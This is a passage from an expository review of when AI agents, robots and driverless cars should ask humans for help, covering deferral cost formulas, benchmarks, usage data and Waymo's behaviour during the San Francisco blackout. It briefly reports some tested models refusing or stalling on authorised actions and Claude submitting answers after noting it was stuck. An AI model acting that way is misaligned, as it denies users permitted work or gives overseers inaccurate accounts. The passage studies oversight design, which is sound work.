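Zhao and colleagues' agent found the right object in 35.3% of searches when it could ask questions, with an average of 3.6 questions per search. It found the object in 20.0% when it had a full description at the start but couldn't ask questions. This is evidence against settling everything in advance, as the robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) does by resolving ambiguous instructions through dialogue before it acts. An agent searching a house discovers some of its uncertainties along the way, whereas a robot at a table may see all the mugs at once. In the tests, the agent asked about appearance and rooms early, and about the route throughout, often at junctions and dead ends. Most of its requests for confirmation came near the end.

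Asking more questions did not reliably improve success. An earlier agent, GTA, asked 8.3 questions per search and succeeded 26.7% of the time when it could ask freely, compared with 3.4 questions and 26.0% under the pricing system. Two other agents also asked far fewer questions with little change in success. A fourth stopped asking for directions altogether, and its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%.

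These penalties measure how much information an answer gives away, not the burden on the person who answers. Telling a robot which corridor to take may be no more work than describing a cup. *PACT* (2026) penalizes every question equally, dividing the accuracy of the robot's help by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is 90% accurate and asks at every other step scores 0.6, the same as one that is 60% accurate and never asks. To decide how often a robot should interrupt someone who is cooking, a designer would need a penalty based on the person's time, which neither measure includes.

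### Who answers

Most of these helpers are programs with far more information than a person would have. In *SAIN* (2026), for example, the helper is given the target's appearance, its location and the layout of the building. In *VLNVerse* (2025), advice from a language model raised an agent's success from 42.2% to 67.0%, while a picture of the destination made almost no difference. These results measure how much an agent can gain from good answers, but a real householder may not be able to give such answers.

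*DialNav* (2025) uses a remote guide who knows the destination and has pictures of the building, but must infer where the agent is from its messages. The agent therefore has to describe its surroundings when it asks for help. If it calls a study a bedroom, the guide may send directions that are correct but start from the wrong room. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) uses the same task with a model as the guide.

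*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026) replaced the program that answered Gemini 3 Flash's questions with human annotators and found similar success rates, so programs may be reasonable substitutes for people when testing whether questions are clear. This was a test of question-asking, with a model that the researchers considered too large for use in navigation. The people took 4 to 15 seconds to answer, while the program could answer in 2. But the annotators were there to answer questions, so the result doesn't show how well someone would answer while doing something else.

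### When an answer is not enough

KnowNo needs a short list of possible actions, which is hard to provide for *vision-language-action models* because they turn camera images and an instruction directly into a stream of small movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a second network to recognise when the robot needs help, based on the model's uncertainty about successive tokens. It worked most reliably with detailed labels of when help was needed, but coarser labels were a practical alternative. The researchers used conformal prediction only as a baseline and concluded that these robots need methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

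Some movement problems can't be solved by asking a question. A robot can ask which cup to pick up, but if it can't close its fingers around the handle, it has to hand over control. In *Assistron* (2026), a robot arm moves towards an object by itself, but its model is too imprecise for the final contact. When the system detects that contact is about to begin, it suspends its control of the gripper and lets the user guide the fine movements with a joystick.

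## When the human is slow or absent

A robot arm that waits for its user to pick up a joystick will wait indefinitely if she has left the room. Most deferral models don't account for a slow or absent human. For example, the basic rule and Plaut and colleagues' guarantees both assume that an answer always comes in time. The exceptions are the queueing models and HANNA, where helpers are few and far apart.

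A system that asks a person for help may get an answer too late to be useful, or never get one. The person may answer promptly without having understood the situation. Many systems may also ask at once and overwhelm a staff that copes easily on an ordinary day. A system therefore needs a *fallback*, which is what it does when it asks for help and gets no answer.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation before it goes. The assistants give the car information or advice, which it can reject, but they don't steer it.

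In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said the average wait for an assistant was "a matter of seconds" and that its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble under this arrangement from noon, when it detected the first dark signals, until about 5 p.m. Requests then rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

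Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so this doesn't mean that 1,500 cars stalled, as some accounts reported. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* also reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Dividing the number of stops by the number of crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals.

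SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. So people who wanted a car moved also had to wait. The agency cautions that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

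### Why average demand is a poor guide

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and each request takes an assistant one minute. That makes 10 requests a minute on average. If the cars need help independently of one another, the standard deviation is about 3, and 20 assistants are enough in all but about 2 of every 1,000 minutes.

Now suppose the chance is 0.8% in most minutes but 20.8% during a blackout, and that blackouts take up 1% of the time. The average is still 10 requests a minute. But the 20 assistants now face about 8 requests in an ordinary minute and 208 at the start of a blackout. In general, if $N$ cars each need help with probability $p_h$, and the correlation between any two cars' needs is $\rho$, the variance of the number of requests is

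$$N p_h(1-p_h)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

In this example $\rho$ is only 0.04, which would be hard to notice when comparing two cars, but across 1,000 cars it multiplies the standard deviation by more than six.

The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. When requests are independent, their fluctuations partly cancel, so a fleet four times as large needs only about three times as many assistants. The fluctuations don't cancel in a blackout, so four times as many cars send four times as many requests. This is a good reason for the city's proposal that emergency plans scale with fleet size. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, two specialists in automated vehicles, likewise argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

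The surge can also make itself worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an answer to one car may be useless until another has moved. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. The event that causes the surge may also cut the cars off from the people who help them. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo attributes the slow answers to the backlog.

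### Fewer questions, or more people to answer them

Waymo's main remedy was to let the cars make more decisions on their own. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which corroborates a car's reading of a dark signal and lets it cross without requesting confirmation. Because the requests share a cause, one person's judgement about the region replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals.

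The risk is that a car will now go when it should wait. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark intersections, and software that misreads an officer's gestures will probably misread them in every car that runs it. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A remote confirmation might catch this kind of error, though the recall doesn't show that the blackout update was a mistake.

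Koopman blamed the company's operations rather than the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo couldn't support so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had problems. Waymo had little reason to stop at noon, since the cars coped until 5 p.m., but continuing for the next 55 minutes is harder to defend. Waymo's representatives told city supervisors that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic, as The Voice of San Francisco reports. The company acted earlier during a storm in November 2026, reducing its fleet in advance and then pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, though one car still blocked a flooded intersection.

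Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. California has done less so far. Companies there must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials may order cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The 30-second limit does not cover requests from the cars. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during disruptions, found the reply responsive, and approved an expansion of the service in August.

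Outsiders still can't check whether the staffing is adequate. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. At a hearing in March, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. An average response time of a few seconds reveals little about how long cars wait during a surge in requests, when the longest waits cause the harm.

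### Drivers who have looked away

In a *conditionally automated* car, the software drives on certain roads and the person behind the wheel may look away, but must take over when the car signals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of such handovers in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers using a handheld device took longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was urgent, and their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

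A driver with her hands on the wheel may still not know what is happening on the road. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues found that drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner but generally worse than drivers who had seven. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steady their steering. Real drivers therefore show the kind of lapse that Straitouri and colleagues built into their simulated human.

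Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep to their lane automatically, a car that needs its driver to take over keeps driving while it warns her, and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds. If she still doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so it has to detect that the driver is needed well before it reaches the difficulty.

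Remote assistants also have to understand a scene they have only just joined. The senator's investigators cite a federal inquiry into a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but this protection is weakest when a car needs help, because it may lack the information to detect a wrong answer.

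### What to do while nobody answers

Many machines stop when no human responds. That is safe if nothing around them is moving, as for a robot at a kitchen counter, but not for a taxi in a traffic lane with an ambulance behind it. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach if it can't finish its trip. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably class it as conditionally automated rather than as able to manage without a person. Standing still can also create new problems. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours.

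*Waiting until a deadline* is better if the delay does little harm and the system has something safe to do afterwards. If a car needs 15 seconds to reach the kerb, the deadline has to leave it that long. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection to the remote staff. But when the staff have a backlog, a car can have a stable connection and still get no answer, so it also needs a limit on how long it waits for one.

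A *reversible step* lets an agent make progress without settling the question. If an account number may be wrong, a payment agent can save the transfer as a draft. A coding agent can move files to a backup folder instead of deleting them. The step has to stay reversible for as long as the person may be away. If the backup folder empties every night, a file moved there on Friday will be gone when the person returns on Monday.

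An agent can also *continue other work* that doesn't depend on the answer. If it doesn't know which currency a client wants, it can still collect the invoices, but it would have to guess to convert them. When the missing answer concerns the goal itself, there may be little safe work left, and Gulati and colleagues found that such an answer soon loses its value.

*Acting on the best guess* is right when a mistake would do less harm than further delay, or when the system is nearly certain. Drivers do this when a traffic light is out. Guessing is a bad fallback for an irreversible action that needs someone's permission, because silence isn't consent. This matters for coding agents, which may reach such an action when no user is present to approve it.

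### Putting delay and silence into the rule

All of this fits into the comparison of expected costs. As before, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the system and the expert are right, $c$ the review cost, and 1 the cost of a wrong decision. Let $a$ be the probability that an answer arrives before the deadline, $W$ the average time the system spends waiting (including the times when no answer comes), $w$ the harm done by each minute of waiting, and $F$ the expected loss from the fallback. The system should ask when

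$$1-p>c+wW+a(1-q)+(1-a)F.$$

If answers are certain and immediate, $a=1$ and $W=0$, and this is the original rule. If the fallback is to act on the best guess, $F=1-p$, and the condition becomes

$$p<q-\frac{c+wW}{a}.$$

Halving the chance of an answer therefore doubles the effective price of asking.

Suppose a car's assistants are right 99% of the time, each minute of waiting for a review adds 0.01 to the loss, and the review itself adds nothing. On an ordinary day, the assistants answer every request, after six seconds on average. In a surge, they answer only half within the five-minute deadline, and the average wait is four minutes.

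| Conditions | Fallback | Expected loss from fallback | Ask if the car's probability of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Never needed | – | 98.9% |
| Surge | Pull over | 0.03 | 94% |
| Surge | Act on the best guess | $1-p$ | 91% |
| Surge | Stay in the lane | 0.30 | 80.5% |

A self-driving car with 95% confidence in its decision should ask a human on an ordinary day, but drive on during a surge in requests for help. If it keeps using its ordinary confidence threshold during a surge, it joins a queue that is likely to cause more harm than the car's own mistakes would.

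The last row also shows that a system with a bad fallback has to take more risks. A car that can only stop in its lane should cross even when it has nearly a one in five chance of being wrong, a risk nobody would accept from a taxi. The proposals made after the blackout change different parts of the formula. Waymo's regional information raises $p$, and Cummings' backup staff would raise $a$ and shorten $W$. Smith's minimum standard for stopping would lower $F$, which helps even if the other measures fail.

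The same losses determine how long the system should wait for an answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone is on duty and, if so, a 50% chance that she answers in any given minute. The probability that someone is there falls with each minute of silence, to 53% after three minutes and 36% after four. If an answer would raise the chance of a correct decision by 10 points, and each minute of delay is as bad as a 2-point drop in that chance, another minute is worthwhile only while the probability that someone is there exceeds 40%. The system should therefore stop waiting after four minutes without an answer. If an automatic reply gave the number of requests ahead in the queue, the system could decide at once whether to wait.

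## Whether language-model agents escalate at the right moments

Every rule so far compares a price with the probability that the system is right. An agent built on a language model often has to estimate that probability itself, which requires both weighing known risks and noticing unknown ones. If an agent knows that one in ten of the account numbers it looks up is wrong, and knows what a wrong payment and a colleague's time cost, it can decide whether to ask with simple arithmetic. But if the company has two suppliers with the same name and the agent has come across only one of them, it will pay that one with complete confidence because it doesn't know there is a risk to weigh.

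### Weighing a stated risk

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on predicting decisions that real people had made, such as whether a lender approved a loan. In the first of two turns, the model read the case and a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

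By comparing hints with different accuracies, the researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column below applies the threshold formula in reverse, to find how many reviews an error would have to cost for that threshold to be the best one:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
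| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | – |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

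Nobody had told the models how bad an error was compared with a review, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from treating an error as 11 times as bad as a review to treating it as twice as bad, probably without realising it.

Without a hint, a model must rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated. The estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78% only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

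The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason at greater length. The table gives the share of decisions to act or escalate that were right:

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

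Stating the costs helped mainly in combination with reasoning. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from stating the costs alone, although the paper's introduction claims that this has no effect. The gain may have occurred because GPT-5-mini does some reasoning even at its lowest setting.

Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, convert it to an error rate, multiply that by the relative cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then made only one mistake across six cost ratios, on a case where the two options cost the same. The tests included film recommendations, which it had not seen in training.

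When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the calculation correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model could estimate its own accuracy. If it assumes an accuracy of 80% for every case, it acts whenever an error is 2 or 4 times as bad as a review and escalates whenever an error is at least 8 times as bad. At a ratio of 2 it should nearly always act, and at 50 it should nearly always escalate, so a made-up accuracy does little harm there. At a ratio of 4, the right choice depends on whether the true accuracy is above 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate how likely it was to be right, because the training examples always supplied that number.

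An ordinary program could do the same calculation in one line of code, so an organisation that has measured its agent's accuracy on each type of case can solve this half of the problem without relying on the model's judgement.

### Noticing a gap

Such measurements don't help an agent that has misunderstood its task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they lack information. Half of its 300 tasks require a change to a real software project, and half require a database query. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task. Some gaps are missing facts, such as how short a pit stop has to be to count as "quick". Others are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, or contradictions, such as a request for northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

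An agent can rarely fill these gaps by guessing, because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. The agent also has to start work to find most of the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 63% of them when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A signal like ReDAct's, which measures how sure a model is of its next action, may not help, since an agent can be sure of every step in a plan based on a false assumption.

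The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Recall, $R$, is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, $P$, is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number, so it is only 14.5%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

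Ask-F1 gives equal weight to needless questions and missed gaps, which doesn't fit the benchmark's own tasks. In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds all of them with eight questions scores 67%. An agent that asks two good questions and misses the other two gaps gets the same score, although only the first agent can finish the task. The deferral rules avoid this problem by weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake.

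The next table compares how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information and when it had to ask for what was missing:

| Model | Database: full information | Database: has to ask | Database: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: has to ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
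| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

The fall is so steep partly because an agent has to find every gap. If Claude has a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it finds all four in only 15% of attempts and has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Its actual score on the database tasks is also 38%, and the same calculation gives Gemini's score of 34%. But the calculation greatly underestimates the GPT models' scores, so the gaps they found were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

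The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Among database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it did so in 9 of 20 when it could not ask questions and in 8 of 20 when it could.

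### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for a question about an open gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task it earned the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding one more is therefore worth $0.3+0.25=0.55$, and a question is worth asking if its chance of finding a gap is above

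$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.55}\approx 15\%.$$

That is a low price for someone's attention. A company with busy staff would want a larger penalty for useless questions.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model hadn't just learned to ask more. It also solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. Training on one kind of task improved its questions on the other, which suggests a fairly general skill. But both kinds used the same type of annotated gap and the same answering program, and each had only 30 test tasks.

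More recent models do much better than those in the original study. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3%. These figures are apparently the share of all 300 tasks solved within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 25% in the original study, so it's safer to compare leaderboard scores with each other than with the paper's.

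The best agents now evidently find most of the gaps, unless they were trained on the 200 public tasks. But an agent with a high pass rate could still ask many needless questions, and a person would have to answer all of them.

In the benchmark, a program answers instead of a person. It compares each question with the list of gaps and returns either the exact missing information or the words "irrelevant question". Under the rule for slow or absent experts, the program counts as an expert that always answers immediately and is nearly always right. A real client may be in a meeting, or may never have decided how short a quick pit stop is. People are more helpful with vague questions, because they can often work out what is meant, while the program rejects them.

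### How much a question is worth

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so an agent that never asks is always wrong. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) include tasks where asking is unnecessary. They removed details from long tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. In 70 of the 285, the agents could work out the details by themselves.

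On 100 tasks that required software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all the original versions. It completed 47% of the altered versions without asking questions and 78% when it could ask a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 percentage points from asking. Over 300 attempts, Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 asked about 500. Sonnet therefore solved one extra task for about every 6 questions, and GPT-5.2 solved one for about every 16.

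Asking rarely was a less effective strategy for Sonnet on coding tasks, where it asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and went from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. How a detail goes missing may also matter. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

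They also told Sonnet how busy its user was. When the user was supposedly sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, compared with 124 when the user was an executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With no such description it asked 186. Pu and colleagues scored each version by the average share of a task's requirements that the agent met:

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
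|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |

Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by the average gain per question, which is the same for the first two rows, but deciding when to stop depends on the gain from the extra questions. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 added only 2.3 points, or 0.03 per question. A user who thinks another question is worth answering only if it adds at least 0.05 points should therefore prefer the middle row. The differences come from single runs, so they are only a rough guide, but a sentence about the user's time did change the agent's behaviour in the right direction.

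Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, take the decision out of the agent's hands. They let a separate rule decide when it needs help, which may come from a person or from a tool. Let $v(x)$ be the probability that help would turn the agent's wrong answer to task $x$ into a right one. As with deferral, low confidence alone is not a reason to ask. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while missing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases in which help would have made the difference. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule asks when

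$$v(x)>\tau,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ chosen to meet that target.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks, and $v(x)$ is 0.6 for 200 of them, 0.2 for 300 and 0.02 for 500. On average, help would make the difference on $120+60+10=190$ tasks. To miss at most 10% of these, the agent has to ask for help on 171 of them. It can do this by asking about all 200 tasks in the first group and 255 in the second, 455 in total. If it chose tasks at random, it would need 900 requests.

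In practice nobody knows $v(x)$, and the agent learns whether help was useful only when it asks. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates $v(x)$ with a score, asks for help when the score is above a threshold, and also asks on a small random share of the tasks below it. The threshold rises slightly when help proves useful on a task above it. It drops sharply when help proves useful on one of the random tasks below it, because that task represents many similar ones on which the agent didn't ask.

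They tested this with three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. They set the algorithm to miss useful help as often as each model did when it decided for itself whether to ask. With rules learned from the content of the task, the algorithm asked for help less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and task. Rules based on the model's confidence in its answer were unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests than the model made.

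These results mean that the models wasted many requests when they chose for themselves when to ask, but the models were fairly old and small (the strongest was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash). Matching their rate of missed help is also a modest goal, since Gemini missed 34% of the household-planning cases in which help would have improved its plan. The method also ignores the possibility that help makes an output worse. If a helper's answer corrects 10% of an agent's outputs on some type of task and spoils another 10%, $v(x)$ is 0.1, but asking brings no net improvement.

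Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at different points in a task and found that when an agent asks matters as well as how often. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared two approaches for agents that build new software from a client's incomplete requirements. Agents either asked all their questions before coding or could keep asking as they worked. Both models tested did better when they asked everything first. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked first and on 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the numbers were 29 and 3.

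This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents had to start work to find the gaps. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent that builds something new can read the client's materials and see what is missing, but one that joins an existing project finds many of the gaps while working. The paper's own explanation is that agents that keep asking may confuse the client's latest answers with their earlier assumptions. If so, agents might avoid much of the disadvantage by keeping better records.

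### Benchmarks that reward guessing

One reason agents ask too little may be that asking is rarely rewarded. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that most benchmarks score only the final result. AgentBench, for example, checks the final state of a database, so an agent that guesses the right record number gets the same score as one that verified it. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while stopping to ask may earn nothing. Some graders for web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The paper calls the resulting tendency to go ahead "compliance bias".

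They tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in staff administration and the running of computer systems. In 120 tasks, the agent lacked some information, confirmation or permission that it needed. In the other 24 it had everything, including the user's explicit approval. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of unsafe actions that the agent stopped, and the second is the percentage of authorised actions that it carried out:

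| Model | No instruction | Instructed to pause when unsure | Separate software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |

When instructed to pause, GPT-4o carried out only 1 of the 24 authorised actions, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same instruction improved Gemini's results on both measures. The software check in the last column runs whenever the agent tries to use a tool. It looks for missing fields, confirms the state of the system and uses a second model to judge whether the user has approved the action. It works much like an approval prompt that appears only when needed.

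Such a check works for gaps its designers can list in advance, such as a payroll change without an employee number. It would not catch a misreading of "quick pit stop", because the resulting query has every field filled in.

The results only partly fit the explanation about incentives. Claude Opus 4.6 refused most authorised actions before anyone had told it to be careful, which is the opposite of a bias towards going ahead. Benchmarks that reward completion can't easily explain that, so the way each company trains its models probably matters too. With only 24 authorised tasks, each task shifts the second number by about 4 points.

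### Questions in everyday use

In a benchmark, researchers know where the gaps are and can count the ones an agent misses. They don't know this for ordinary work, so the evidence from use is less direct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

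Anthropic found that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it stops twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Retellings often get the first comparison wrong. For example, ai-agent-economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it.

Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

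| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
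| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% in the third row closely resemble the questions that HiL-Bench measures. A request for a password takes little judgement, because the agent can't go on without one. On the users' side, some of the 32% who supplied context or corrections were probably giving Claude information it should have asked for. Neither column includes wrong assumptions by Claude that the user never noticed.

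Anthropic interprets Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. The ratio alone doesn't show whether Claude asks when it should. If complex tasks contain five times as many gaps as simple ones, an agent that asks only twice as often on them is still asking too rarely.

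Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse results, at least among people who know the tool well. In the wider user base, users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The more experienced users also more often let Claude run without approving each action, so they may have been relying on interruptions to catch problems they no longer checked for in advance.

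## People approving an agent's actions

An agent that asks a person to approve nearly every action follows an extreme deferral policy, with a threshold for acting alone that almost no action meets. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. The policy's value depends on how often the person stops a bad action, though it looks safe because she has the last word on everything.

Let $d$ be the probability that an action is harmful and $k$ the share of harmful actions that the person stops. If the agent acts alone, no harm occurs with probability $1-d$. With approval, no harm occurs with probability $1-d(1-k)$. The difference, $dk$, takes the place of $q-p$ in the deferral rule. If a harmful action costs $H$ and a prompt costs $c$, asking is worthwhile when

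$$dkH>c.$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the damage takes ten hours to repair. The expected harm is then 36 seconds of repair work per action. An approval prompt is worth up to 36 seconds of the person's time if she stops every harmful action, 18 seconds if she stops half of them, and nothing if she approves everything.

### What paid testers let through

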